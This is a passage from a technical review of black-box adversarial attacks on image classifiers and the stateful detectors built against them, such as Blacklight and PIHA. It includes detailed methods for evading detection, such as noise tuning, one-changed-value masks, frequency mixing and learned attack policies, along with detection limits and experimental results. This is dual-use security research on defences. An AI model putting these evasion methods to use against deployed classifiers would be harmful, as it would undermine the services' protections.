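The number of extra queries needed to evade a detector also depends on how efficient the attack is without one. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, standard NES without a detector took 14,324 queries per ImageNet photograph, more than the 10,551 that OARS-NES needed to get past Blacklight. *AdvQDet* tested both versions of NES without a detector on ImageNet, where OARS-NES took about 5,200 queries and standard NES about 13,300. Spacing queries further apart evidently doesn't always slow an attack down,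 and the usual settings aren't always the most efficient. A fairer measure of how many queries a detector adds would compare OARS with the best available attack on an undefended model.

### Quick fixes for the defender

The simplest response is to make Blacklight match images that are less alike. Feng and colleagues raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, so two images could match if they shared only about a third of their hashes instead of half. OARS then spaced its queries more widely, and every attack still succeeded on more than 63% of CIFAR-10 images.

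The change also raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10's makers drew on, which means about 9,000 wrongly flagged queries instead of 2,000. The attack still succeeded most of the time.

Changing how Blacklight computes its hashes didn't help either. Feng and colleagues varied the width of the colour-value bins and the length of the windows that Blacklight hashes, adjusting the threshold each time to keep the false positive rate at 0.2%. The paper appears to label these two settings in reverse order, so the table below uses the order that matches Blacklight's published defaults.

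| Attack | Bins of 20 levels | Bins of 100 levels | Windows of 10 values | Windows of 50 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 97% | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Square | 93% | 94% | 93% | 97% |
| HSJA | 88% | 89% | 85% | 91% |
| QEBA | 100% | 96% | 95% | 100% |
| SurFree | 99% | 81% | 80% | 97% |
| Boundary | 94% | 99% | 99% | 89% |

Every attack succeeded on at least 80% of images, and under every setting at least one reached 99%. Several changes to the default settings weakened the defense. SurFree, for example, succeeded on 81% of images with the defaults and on 99% with narrower bins. None of the alternatives was much better than the defaults.

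Feng and colleagues also replaced Blacklight's hash with two perceptual hashes, PHash and Facebook's image-matching hash PDQ. OARS-NES succeeded on 99% of CIFAR-10 images against PHash and 96% against PDQ. Their earlier version had tried three perceptual hashes with similar results. At thresholds that kept false positives acceptable, detection dropped sharply as the noise between queries increased.

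Blacklight worked better on large images when a learned encoder replaced its hash. In the earlier version, Feng and colleagues tested a neural network trained to recognise altered copies of the same picture. After the tuned NES attack, the ImageNet classifier was still right on 44% of images with the encoder, compared with 8% with Blacklight's own hash. After the tuned Boundary attack, it was right on 55% with the encoder and 30% with the hash. The encoder did much worse on CIFAR-10, where the classifier was right on only 11% of images after NES and 12.4% after Boundary. The encoder was the most promising replacement they tried, but it was still far from a complete defence.

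Running two detectors at once gave a smaller improvement. The service rejects a query if either Blacklight or PIHA finds a match, and the attacker doesn't need to know which one did. OARS treats the pair as a single detector and looks for a spacing between queries that triggers neither.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Blacklight alone | PIHA alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 83% | 81% |
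| Square | 93% | 99% | 95% |
| HSJA | 82% | 76% | 67% |
| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| SurFree | 81% | 67% | 63% |
| Boundary | 98% | 90% | 89% |

Using both detectors lowered attack success rates by at most nine points compared with the stronger detector alone. HSJA's rate fell the most, and its successful runs took 3,159 queries on average, about twice as many as against Blacklight alone. No other attack's rate fell by more than four points, and Square succeeded slightly more often than it had against Blacklight alone. The service would also wrongly reject any ordinary query that either detector flagged, so its false positive rate would rise.

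Feng and colleagues reported no experiment on the remaining idea, returning random answers instead of rejections. This may cause an attacker more trouble than the other fixes, because an attacker who doubts an answer can't check it by sending the image again. The second copy would collide with the first and get a random answer too. The attacker would have to judge from many queries whether a given spacing produces mostly genuine answers. How many queries this would take, and whether the attack's total would still be low, remains untested.

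### A first test on text

In the 2022 version of their paper, Li and colleagues presented text classification as evidence that Blacklight works beyond images. They tested it against TextFooler, an attack that makes a classifier mislabel a text by replacing words with synonyms. TextFooler first deletes one word at a time to find which words most affect the classifier's output, then tries synonyms for those words, so almost all its queries are near-copies of the same text. To detect them, Blacklight converts each text into a list of numbers and hashes the list.

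Feng and colleagues confirmed that this works against the standard attack. On 100 film reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when they added Blacklight. They then used OARS to tune the edit distance between queries, and added or removed words and spaces to reach that distance. This attack succeeded on 78% of the reviews, changing 20% of the words on average.

The result shows that an attacker can infer the detector's matching distance from its rejections for text as well as for images. It is weaker evidence that an attacker can produce useful adversarial examples this way. In a 200-word review, a 20% change affects 40 words, which a reader would probably notice. Adding or removing words can also change the review's meaning. If the attack deletes "not" from "not worth watching", the classifier may be right to call the review positive. The image experiments rule out most such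 cases with a small perturbation budget, but a count of changed words doesn't show whether the meaning is the same. Feng and colleagues described these results as preliminary and left reducing the number of changed words to future work.

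## Why stricter matching also blocks ordinary users

Every stateful detector has a setting for how alike two queries must be to count as a match. A stricter setting catches attack queries that are less alike, but it also matches more unrelated pictures, as Feng and colleagues found when they raised Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. In a 2023 workshop paper, Hooda and colleagues (the same six researchers) derived upper limits on the share of attack queries that a detector can catch at a given false positive rate, then measured the trade-off for Blacklight and PIHA.

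### A detector that only rounds

The analysis starts with a toy model in which an image is a list of *d* numbers. The feature extractor rounds each number to the nearest whole number, so each falls into a bin one unit wide. Two images match only if all *d* rounded numbers agree.

Each ordinary image is assumed to lie near its own grid point *p*, a list of whole numbers, with some random scatter. A false positive occurs when an image lies so far from its grid point that it rounds to a different one. This assumption favours the defender, because real images are not so evenly spaced.

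The attacker sends an image *x*, then a noisy copy *x* + δ. As in NES, the noise is Gaussian, and β sets its strength. The upper limit on detection follows in three steps:

1. The original *x* rounds to its own grid point with probability 1 − α<sup>fp</sup>, where α<sup>fp</sup> is the false positive rate.
2. If it does, the copy escapes by rounding to anything else. Escape is least likely when *x* lies exactly on the grid point, because every number is then half a unit from both edges of its bin.
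3. From there, the copy still matches only if none of the *d* noise values is larger than 0.5 in either direction. One value stays within that limit with probability 2Φ(0.5/β) − 1, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For all *d* values, this probability is raised to the power *d*.

The detection rate α<sup>det</sup> therefore satisfies

$$\alpha^{det} \le 1-(1-\alpha^{fp})\left[1-\left(2\Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\right)-1\right)^{d}\right]$$

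Hooda and colleagues print a different expression in the square brackets, (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))<sup>*d*</sup>, which is the probability that all *d* numbers leave their bins. But the copy escapes if even one does. Their formula is still a valid upper limit, but it is far too loose to be useful. For a CIFAR-10 image, the limit stays above 99.999% even when β is a hundred times the width of a bin.

### Why a little more noise matters

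The table applies the corrected formula with a false positive rate near zero. It uses the image sizes of CIFAR-10 (3,072 colour values) and a typical ImageNet photograph (150,528).

| Noise strength β | Chance that one value leaves its bin | Highest detection rate, 3,072 values | Highest detection rate, 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 in 1.7 million | 99.8% | 92% |
| 0.12 | 1 in 32,000 | 90.9% | 1% |
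| 0.15 | 1 in 1,200 | 7.2% | practically 0% |

Increasing the noise from 0.10 to 0.15 takes the detector from near-perfect to almost useless on the smaller image. If the input were a single number, detection would still be 99.9% at 0.15. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at β = 0.15 the noise pushes an average of 2.6 of them across an edge. Larger images have more values that could cross, so weaker noise has the same effect.

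Accepting more false positives hardly helps in this model. At β = 0.15, raising the false positive rate from zero to 1% lifts the limit only from 7.2% to 8.1%. Widening the bins would help the defender more, because the noise would be smaller relative to the bin width. But a wider bin can contain the grid points of several ordinary images, and the detector would then match those images with each other.

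Requiring every number to match makes the toy detector more fragile than a real one, but placing the original at the centre of its bins makes it more robust. Values in a real picture often lie near the edge of a bin. With Blacklight's 50-level bins, standard NES noise moves around 15 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values into another bin, so a detector that required an exact match would miss nearly every query. Blacklight catches these queries because it accepts a partial match.

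### A limit for other feature extractors

The second theorem replaces rounding with a general feature extractor *H*. The detector flags a query if its features lie within a distance τ of those of a stored query. The theorem assumes that distances between features stay roughly in proportion to distances between images:

$$K_L\|x_1-x_2\| \le \|H(x_1)-H(x_2)\| \le K_U\|x_1-x_2\|$$

The Lipschitz constants *K*<sub>L</sub> and *K*<sub>U</sub> are the smallest and largest factors by which the extractor can scale a distance. If they are equal, the extractor scales every distance by the same factor, so comparing features is equivalent to comparing pixels.

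To catch a noisy copy, the detector needs a threshold of at least *K*<sub>L</sub> times the length of the noise. But a high threshold also matches ordinary images. If *M* is the average distance between two ordinary images, Markov's inequality says that at most a fraction *M*/*t* of pairs can be more than *t* apart. A false positive rate of α<sup>fp</sup> therefore limits the threshold to *K*<sub>U</sub>*M*/(1 − α<sup>fp</sup>). Combining the two conditions gives

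$$\alpha^{det} \le \frac{\gamma\left(d/2,\; R^2/(2\beta^2)\right)}{\Gamma(d/2)}, \qquad R = \frac{K_U\,M}{K_L\,(1-\alpha^{fp})}$$

Here Γ and γ are the complete and lower incomplete gamma functions, which describe how the length of Gaussian noise varies. The limit on detection is the probability that the noise has length at most *R*, the greatest length the detector could still match. It rises if ordinary images are more spread out or if the extractor can stretch some distances much more than others, and it falls as the attacker's noise gets stronger.

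This limit is too high to explain why existing attacks succeed. The length of the noise is nearly always close to β√*d*, so the limit stays near 100% until a noisy copy is about as far from the original as an unrelated picture is. If unrelated pictures typically differed by 0.3 per colour value, β would have to reach about 0.3. The weakest noise OARS tries on CIFAR-10 is a sixth of that, and it is already enough to evade Blacklight. Standard attacks keep their queries much closer together still. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were, on average, 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of images.

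The false positive rate also has little effect on the formula's result. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% increases the permitted noise length by less than 1%. The theorem defines a false positive as a match between two ordinary images, but a real detector compares each query with every stored image. If it stores a million images and matches are independent, flagging only 0.1% of ordinary queries requires any given pair to have about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching. At such low rates, false positives depend on the few most similar pairs, whose distances are hard to infer from the average distance *M*.

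The theorem also doesn't cover many extractors used in practice. If *K*<sub>L</sub> is above zero, two different images can never have the same features. The 2019 similarity encoder compresses 3,072 values into 256 numbers, and no continuous function can do that without giving some different images the same code. Hashes also give some different images the same output. In both cases *K*<sub>L</sub> is zero, so the theorem does not rule out 100% detection.

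A better extractor could therefore improve both rates. *AdvQDet* uses the same Gaussian model to argue that a stronger encoder should be able to separate natural images from attack queries, because natural images are well spread out while attack queries cluster together.

### Measurements on Blacklight and PIHA

Hooda and colleagues then measured the trade-off by varying each detector's threshold and recording how many noisy copies it caught, at four noise strengths, and how many ordinary images it flagged. To measure false positives, they used a million images each from ImageNet and TinyImages, the collection of nearly 80 million small pictures from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. The exception was PIHA on ImageNet, where they used 100,000 images and extrapolated because the computation was too slow. They measured detection rates on only 100 images.

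At every noise strength, catching more noisy copies meant flagging more ordinary images. Stronger noise led to more false positives at the same detection rate. PIHA could reach higher detection rates than Blacklight on the small images, but both did poorly on ImageNet once β rose above 0.01.

For Blacklight, part of the reason may be its longer windows on ImageNet, which contain 50 values instead of 20. If values are spread evenly across the bins, a colour value has about a 4% chance of moving to another bin at β = 0.01. About 44% of 20-value windows would then stay unchanged, but only 13% of 50-value windows.

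The researchers also tested whether the Lipschitz constants predict which extractor does better. They made 10,000 pairs of an image and a noisy copy, with β = 0.01, and divided each pair's feature distance by its pixel distance. On ImageNet, this ratio varied more for PIHA than for Blacklight, which suggests that PIHA has a larger *K*<sub>U</sub>/*K*<sub>L</sub>. PIHA also had higher detection rates, as the researchers had predicted.

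Two extractors are too few to establish a pattern, and a higher upper limit doesn't guarantee better detection. An extractor that magnified noise and shrank the differences between unrelated pictures could have the same ratio and perform much worse. The test also included no pairs of unrelated pictures, so it couldn't show whether PIHA separates those better.

PIHA did better than Blacklight in this test, but in Feng and colleagues' experiments with complete attacks, standard NES sometimes succeeded against PIHA and never against Blacklight. Those experiments used each detector's usual settings, whereas the curves compare the two detectors at equal false positive rates.

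### What stronger noise costs the attacker

The two theorems describe only whether the detector catches a query, and in both of them stronger noise can only help the attacker. But stronger noise also makes the gradient estimate less accurate, so the attacker gets more answers but learns less from each one. Hooda and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy by following gradients estimated at different noise strengths and recording how much the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, increased. It increased less when the gradients were estimated with stronger noise.

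Hooda and colleagues also offer a theorem about this effect, but it can't be right as printed. It compares the length of the true gradient with that of an estimate computed from the noise. As β approaches zero, the estimate shrinks to zero, yet under the theorem the two lengths would almost certainly be similar. The measurements are better evidence, although they cover individual gradient estimates and can't be used to predict how many queries a complete attack will take.

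An attacker can make the noise much stronger before the search fails. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2019 with the label-only version of NES, which estimates each score by sampling random variations within a set radius. Increasing the radius from 0.001 to 0.064 raised the average distance between an image and its 50 nearest samples from 0.032 to 2.32, and the attack was still reasonably successful. However, they allowed up to five million queries per attempt, so the result doesn't show that such an attack would work with few queries.

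### When ordinary queries really are similar

Datasets such as ImageNet consist mostly of unrelated pictures, so false positive rates measured on them may be much lower than those in a real service. Customers may send successive frames of a video, and many people may upload the same popular picture. If all users share one store of past queries, only the first person to upload that picture would get an answer.

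*Query Provenance Analysis* tested detectors on ordinary video. The researchers randomly picked 100 of the 3,425 clips of people in YouTube Faces, submitted every frame as a query, and repeated the test ten times. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames and PIHA flagged 23.66%. These detectors flag queries that are nearly identical, as successive frames are when the camera stays still for a second.

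Lee and colleagues tried to tune Blacklight to avoid such errors. They gave it 100 sequences of 50 queries from each of four sources, first with its default settings and then with settings chosen to maximise its overall accuracy. The table shows how many sequences it flagged.

| Source of the sequences | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, tuned | ImageNet, default | ImageNet, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
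| Attacks | 100 | 53 | 100 | 41 |
| Randomly chosen images | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one picture | 97 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |

After tuning, Blacklight raised no false alarms but missed about half of the attacks, even though four of the five attack methods in the test did nothing to evade it. The exact balance depends on the test, in which three quarters of the sequences were harmless, so tuning for the highest accuracy favoured settings that rarely raised an alarm. Few ordinary customers would send fifty noisy copies of one picture, but the camera stills are a realistic example of ordinary use.

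When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose that 100 of a million queries belong to attacks, and the detector flags 98% of those and 0.2% of ordinary queries. It would flag 98 attack queries and about 2,000 ordinary ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. *Query Provenance Analysis* ran its main tests on simulated traffic in which attack queries were much more common, at 1% of the total. Averaged over those tests, 77% of the queries that Blacklight flagged were part of an attack.

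How much a false alarm matters depends on what the detector does next. When a query matches, AdvQDet returns the stored answer for the most similar earlier query instead of rejecting the new one. For two frames of the same scene, that answer is probably correct. But if the detector matches pictures from different classes, an ordinary user gets a wrong answer without any warning. Ali, Azad and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that AdvQDet's developers never reported how often this happens, and they recommend that every evaluation measure false detections. They count a match as an error only when the images come from different classes, so most of the video frames that Blacklight rejected would not count.

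Both theorems apply to one attack query at a time, so they don't limit what a detector could learn from a series of queries. In the toy model with β = 0.15, the detector catches at most 7.2% of noisy copies. At that rate, an attacker who sent 50 copies would get answers to about 46 of them, but would have a 98% chance of at least one match. A detector that combined evidence from several queries could recognise the attack from the occasional matches and ignore isolated matches between ordinary pictures. The detector proposed in *Query Provenance Analysis* judges groups of related queries this way and flagged only 0.23% of the video frames.

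## 2022 to 2026: attacks that evade matching with little or no probing

OARS needs rejections to determine how far apart its queries must be. Several other attacks need few or none, either because their queries rarely match each other or because the attacker trains the search beforehand. Most tests of these attacks used Blacklight, so it matters whether an attack evades stateful detection in general or only Blacklight's image hashing.

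### Changing frequencies instead of pixels

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry the broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves carry edges and fine texture. *F-Mixup*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (not the Li and colleagues who built Blacklight), proposed attacking a classifier by altering these waves instead of individual pixels. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, and people and neural networks respond differently to the higher ones. The attacker needs only the predicted label.

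Each wave runs across the whole picture, so altering one changes almost every pixel slightly. A frequency change can therefore affect all of Blacklight's hash windows, while a Square Attack query leaves most of them intact. But the hashes change only if enough pixel values move into a different 50-level bin.

In 2022 the same group combined frequency mixing with HSJA and reported that the combination got past Blacklight. Lee and colleagues re-tested it in 2026 and found a much smaller effect. They mixed the first 50 queries of each attack into a stream of 7,000 ordinary pictures. With its default settings, Blacklight flagged 87% of the frequency-mixing queries on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, compared with 100% and 98% for ordinary HSJA. At the CIFAR-10 rate, the attacker would get six or seven answers from 50 queries. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether an attack could succeed with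 so few.

The 2022 work also proposed a detector that doesn't compare images. It flags an account when many of its queries get nearly equal probabilities for the two most likely classes, because hard-label attacks spend much of their time near the decision boundary. Lee and colleagues object that an attacker who has reached the boundary is already close to success and can switch accounts.

FastDrop, the attack in *A Few Seconds Can Change Everything*, removes frequencies from an image instead of adding noise. It gradually drops high-frequency information until the image nears the decision boundary, then works out which frequencies to drop or restore to keep the change small. It reportedly succeeded about 90% of the time against Blacklight, while rival attacks almost never succeeded. It also needs far fewer queries than other hard-label attacks, which leaves fewer chances for a collision.

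### Searching for a region instead of a point

Most attacks look for a single misclassified image. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, look for a centre *x′* around which most or many noisy images are misclassified. The centre has to satisfy

$$\Pr_{\epsilon\sim\varphi}\left[f(x'+\epsilon)\neq y\right]\ge p$$

where φ is a noise distribution, usually Gaussian, and *p* is a success probability that the attacker chooses. One version of the attack works as follows:

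1. The attacker draws random images until one is a suitable centre. To test a centre, it sends 50 copies with fresh noise and counts the wrong labels.
2. From this count, it calculates a lower confidence bound on the share of all such noisy copies that the classifier would get wrong. The centre is suitable if the bound is at least *p*.
3. It moves the centre towards the original by bisection, testing each new centre in the same way.
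4. It makes small further moves that a theorem guarantees to be safe, then draws the finished adversarial example from the noise around the final centre.

A second version finds the first centre with a public, pre-trained neural network. The attacker changes the image, without querying the target, until this network's internal representation of it differs strongly from that of the original. Both versions need only labels and count any wrong class as a success.

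The guarantee is that, with a stated level of confidence, the classifier will misclassify at least a share *p* of the images drawn around the centre, including images the attacker has never sent. It doesn't ensure that any particular image will work, that the change will be small or that a detector will miss the queries. The default *p* is only 10%, and ten wrong labels out of 50 are enough to establish it at 95% confidence.

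The theorem about safe moves contributes little at the default settings. For Gaussian noise of strength σ, it allows a shift δ of the centre if

$$\|\delta\|_2\le\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_{adv})-\Phi^{-1}(p)\right]$$

Here *p*<sub>adv</sub> is the lower bound from the last batch of queries, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The default σ is 0.025. Even if the classifier misclassifies all 50 copies, the bound at 95% confidence is 94%, so the centre can move only about 0.07 in l2 distance. The final images in the ImageNet tests were 14 to 33 from the originals, so most of the progress must come from the ordinary search that precedes these moves.

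Blacklight flagged none of the attack's queries on any dataset. On ImageNet, the version with the pre-trained network cut the classifier's accuracy from 67.9% to 1.4%, using an average of 148 queries per image. The bisection version cut accuracy to zero, using an average of 603 queries per image. The other attacks in the comparison used no disguise, and Blacklight detected 99.9% to 100% of each one's runs.

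The amount of noise explains the result. At σ = 0.025, two noisy copies of the same picture differ by about seven brightness levels per colour value on average. If the values are spread evenly across Blacklight's bins, about 14% of them land in different bins. Fewer than one in 2,000 of the 50-value windows that Blacklight uses on ImageNet would be identical in both copies, which is far too few for a match.

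This requires a larger change to the image. Changing every colour value of an ImageNet photograph by 0.05 gives an l2 distance of about 19.4. The version with the pre-trained network averaged 13.7, but the bisection version averaged 33.1, well above that limit. Hong and colleagues minimise the distance instead of capping it, and they allowed the competing l2 attacks a distance of up to 40. In tests that required a 90% success probability, they used at least four times as much noise, and the ImageNet distances rose to between 42 and 135.

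A service could also look for the noise itself, without using query history. Hong and colleagues trained a neural network that recognised 99% of noisy images at σ = 0.5 but fewer than 1% at σ = 0.025, so it does not help against the default attack.

Lee and colleagues object that the attacker doesn't know the distribution in advance and has to estimate it by sending many similar images, which existing detectors would probably flag. They didn't run the attack. It does send similar images, in batches of 50 noisy copies of one picture, but Blacklight did not flag them. The objection is stronger for detectors that learn to ignore noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, two of the copies are about 1.96 apart in l2 distance, and Chen and colleagues trained their 2019 encoder to match copies with changes averaging up to 2.32.

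### A short attack with added noise

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, use noise in a different kind of search. Their attack, DPAttack, chooses a direction **d** that contains +1 or −1 for every colour value. Each query has the form *x* + *r***d**, so every value moves up or down by the same amount *r*. The attacker looks for a direction in which a small *r* changes the label.

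DPAttack takes its starting direction from the image. It divides the picture into small blocks and measures how much each frequency varies from block to block. It then draws random noise with the same mix of frequencies and keeps only the sign of each value. This uses no queries and starts the search much closer to the decision boundary than a random direction would. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, the average starting distance was 0.078 in l-infinity, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise.

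The attacker then flips the signs of groups of values, checks whether the image is still misclassified, and keeps the flips that allow a smaller *r*. The groups are based on runs of equal signs in the starting direction, and the attacker flips large batches before smaller ones. Within 50 queries, the version that sets its block size automatically succeeded on 55% of images, compared with 22.5% for the best earlier attack.

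To get past Blacklight, Liu and colleagues add fresh Gaussian noise ξ to the direction in each query:

$$x+r\,\mathrm{clip}(\mathbf{d}+\xi,\,-1,\,1)$$

Clipping keeps every change within *r*, so the noise can weaken or reverse a change but never enlarge it. The table gives results against Blacklight with a limit of 100 queries. An attack counted as failed if it was detected even once. The ranges cover the two versions of DPAttack.

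| Attack | Success rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPAttack with noise | 41–43% | 0% |
| DPAttack without noise | 22–24.5% | 76.5–78% |
| Bounce, started from an image of another class | 5% | 95% |
| HSJA and four other hard-label attacks | 0% | 100% |

This works only if the noise is fairly strong. Suppose its standard deviation is 1, as large as the entries of **d**, and *r* has fallen to 0.05. Two queries with the same direction would then differ by about seven brightness levels per value, as in the certifiable attack, and almost no windows would match. With noise a tenth as strong, about half of the 50-value windows would stay the same, which is Blacklight's threshold.

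DPAttack tolerates noise better than most searches because each query changes every value noticeably, and the attacker only has to see whether the label is still wrong.

The comparison provides little evidence about whether DPAttack is stealthier than other methods, because only DPAttack received the added noise. The test also left out OARS, which had defeated Blacklight too. DPAttack's clearest advantage is that it needs few queries, with successful runs averaging about 40. Liu and colleagues also found that DPAttack matched the bisection version of the certifiable attack in success and detection rates, with smaller changes and far fewer queries.

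### One changed value per window

The attacks above change most of the image, but Lee and colleagues showed that an attacker can break Blacklight's matching by changing about one value in twenty. For a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker lays out the colour values in a row, as Blacklight does, and divides them into separate groups of 20, the length of a hash window. It picks one value at random in each group and raises or lowers it by 50 brightness levels, the width of a bin. It draws a new mask of these changes for every query.

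Shifting a value by a full bin width moves it into another bin wherever the bin edges are, so hiding the edges with a secret salt, as Blacklight does, gives no protection against this shift. Lee and colleagues note that shifting by half a bin width works about 65% of the time.

Blacklight's windows overlap, so some fall between two changed values. If the changes are placed randomly, about one window in six should contain none. The masked image therefore shares about a sixth of its windows with the original, and two copies with different masks share about a twentieth. Both are far below the half that Blacklight requires for a match.

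The attacker needs to know the window length and the bin width. Lee and colleagues say trial and error can reveal both with far fewer probes than OARS needs. An attacker who guesses that the service uses the published defaults may need no probes.

The mask alone changes a CIFAR-10 image by an l2 distance of about 2.4, which is within the usual budget of 2.77 but leaves limited room for the adversarial change. But its l-infinity distance is 0.196, nearly four times the usual budget of 0.05. An attacker could leave the mask off the finished image if the classifier still misclassifies it.

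Lee and colleagues report that a Boundary attack with these masks evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings, with the salt switched on. They show one resulting picture but give no success rate. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that no attack succeeded when attackers knew both settings. The search method may explain part of the difference, since the Boundary attack had tolerated altered queries far better than HSJA in their blinding tests.

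### Intended and computed similarity

Lee and colleagues use the mask to illustrate a wider weakness. Checking every stored query for the kind of similarity a detector's designers have in mind would take too long, so the detector computes a faster approximation. An attacker can look for images that are similar in the intended sense but not according to the approximation.

For the intended similarity, Lee and colleagues propose the distance between the two most similar patches of the images:

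$$D(x,y)=\min_{x'\in S_x,\;y'\in S_y} d(x',y')$$

*S*<sub>x</sub> and *S*<sub>y</sub> are the sets of all patches of a given size in the two images, and *d* is an ordinary distance such as l2. A detector that used *D* would catch an attacker who keeps the important part of a picture and changes or moves everything around it. The detector actually uses an approximation, *D̃*, so the attacker wants a pair of images with *D* ≤ ε but *D̃* ≥ δ, where ε is small and δ is large. The detector misses more as the gap between *D* and *D̃* widens.

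Blacklight's approximation loses information because a hash either matches or doesn't. Two windows that differ by 50 levels in a single value are close in l2 distance, while two windows of random values are typically more than 450 levels apart, but the hashes are equally unrelated in both cases. Under the proposed definition, the masked image is at distance zero from the original because some windows are unchanged.

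This definition would also match many unrelated images. Two product photographs that share a patch of plain white background have a distance of zero, whatever the products are. A practical detector would need further evidence before acting on such a match, and Lee and colleagues' detector adds a second test.

Lee and colleagues also analyse detectors that compare only a random sample of patches. The detector's estimate improves as the sample grows and gets worse when fewer pairs of patches are as close as the closest pair. An attacker should therefore scatter small changes over the whole image, as the mask does. The analysis fits Blacklight only loosely, because Blacklight uses a rule that tends to pick the same patches from both images instead of sampling each image separately.

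### Learning how to attack

The methods so far rely on a person's idea for making queries look different. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023; first called *Adversarial Markov Games*) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to find the best settings.

They started with two hard-label attacks, HSJA and BAGS. For HSJA, the program sets the radius of the noise, the number of queries per gradient estimate and the step length. BAGS is a variant of the Boundary attack that favours smooth patterns and the parts of the image where the starting picture and the original differ. For BAGS, the program sets the lengths of the two moves and the strength of both preferences. The program bases its choices on a short summary of the attack so far, including the number of queries used, the share that were misclassified and the remaining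 distance to the original.

The program's decision rule, or policy, has adjustable parameters θ. After *N* complete attacks, training changes θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(\tau_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where τᵢ is the sequence of queries in one attack, *r* is its reward, and π<sub>θ</sub>(τᵢ) is the probability that the policy produces that sequence. Choices that led to high rewards become more likely. In the theoretical version, the reward is the number of queries that escape detection. In the experiments, the attacker can't see this number, so the rewards mainly depend on how much closer it gets to the original image.

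The attacker can't tell when a query has been detected because the detectors in these experiments return a misleading label instead of rejecting the query. Feng and colleagues had suggested a similar defense against OARS but hadn't tested it. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' detector stores the code of the last query it classified as part of an attack. If a new query's code lies within a certain radius of the stored code, the detector returns the second most likely class. A second program learns how large to make the radius.

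Each attack had to produce a chosen class within 5,000 queries and an l2 distance of 3. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 over 100 test attacks.

| Detector | Attack settings | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | standard | 5% | 100% |
| None | learned | 100% | 100% |
| Blacklight | standard | 0% | 15% |
| Blacklight | OARS | 1% | 50% |
| Blacklight | learned | 98% | 78% |
| New detector, fixed radius | standard | 0% | 7% |
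| New detector, fixed radius | learned | 93% | 85% |
| New detector, radius learned against OARS | OARS | 0% | 5% |
| New detector, both sides learning | learned, best case for the attacker | 5% | 23% |

BAGS did much better with learned settings than with OARS, mainly because learning improved the attack even without a detector to evade. With no detector, standard BAGS succeeded only 5% of the time, and learning raised this to 100%. HSJA gives a better comparison of evasion because it always succeeded without a detector. Against Blacklight, it succeeded 78% of the time with learned settings and 50% with OARS.

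Even this comparison puts OARS at a disadvantage, because it couldn't distinguish a detection from an ordinary failure to reach the chosen class. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had OARS treat both as rejections, so it must often have widened its spacing when it hadn't been detected. Despite the misleading labels, it still succeeded half the time with HSJA. On handwritten digits, the learned version of HSJA had a much smaller lead over OARS, 52% to 46%.

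The learned attack doesn't need rejections, but it must first be trained on many complete attacks. The limit of 5,000 queries applies to each attack and excludes this training, during which the researchers also tried up to 30 combinations of settings and rewards. An attacker would have to train on the real service, which requires more queries, or on a copy of the detector that behaves similarly.

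When both sides could learn, the detector usually won. The attacker also learned to rotate, crop or otherwise transform its queries, but these transformations interfered with the search, as query blinding had in earlier work. The classifier's accuracy on harmless images stayed within about 0.3 percentage points of its original 91.7%, so the detector barely affected ordinary users in the test. Those images were randomly chosen pictures with added noise, so the test doesn't show how often the detector would mislead someone who sends successive frames of a video.

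### Which attacks should work on other detectors

The mask is the attack most specific to one detector, Blacklight. It works because changing a single value in a window completely changes the window's hash. PIHA smooths the image before hashing it, which should blur most isolated changes, and a learned encoder would probably give the masked copy almost the same code. But Blacklight can't easily accept near-matches between windows, because its fast lookup depends on exact matches.

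Noise should transfer better to other detectors, because the attacker can strengthen it when a detector matches images that are further apart. But stronger noise makes the finished image worse or the search less accurate, which limits how much the attacker can add. Feng and colleagues' tuned noise attack did much worse on ImageNet when a learned encoder replaced Blacklight's hash. The certifiable attack and DPAttack used a fixed level of noise that was enough to evade Blacklight, and neither has been tested against such an encoder.

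The evidence that frequency mixing evades matching is weaker. Blacklight caught most of the attack's queries in the 2026 re-test, and Lee and colleagues' own detector caught all of them.

Reinforcement learning depends least on a particular hash, because the program receives no information about how the detector compares images. It did well against both Blacklight and a detector based on learned codes. The training method carries over to other detectors, but the trained policy may not. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a new policy for each opponent, so a service that often changes its detector could force the attacker to repeat that training.

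## 2024 to 2026: detectors rebuilt to resist rejection-guided attacks

OARS works only if some spacing between queries gets them past the detector while their answers still guide the search, and if the attacker can find that spacing from the detector's rejections. Four detectors published since 2024 were built to remove one or both conditions. In their designers' own tests, no OARS attack succeeded on more than 20% of images.

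### An encoder trained on disguised copies

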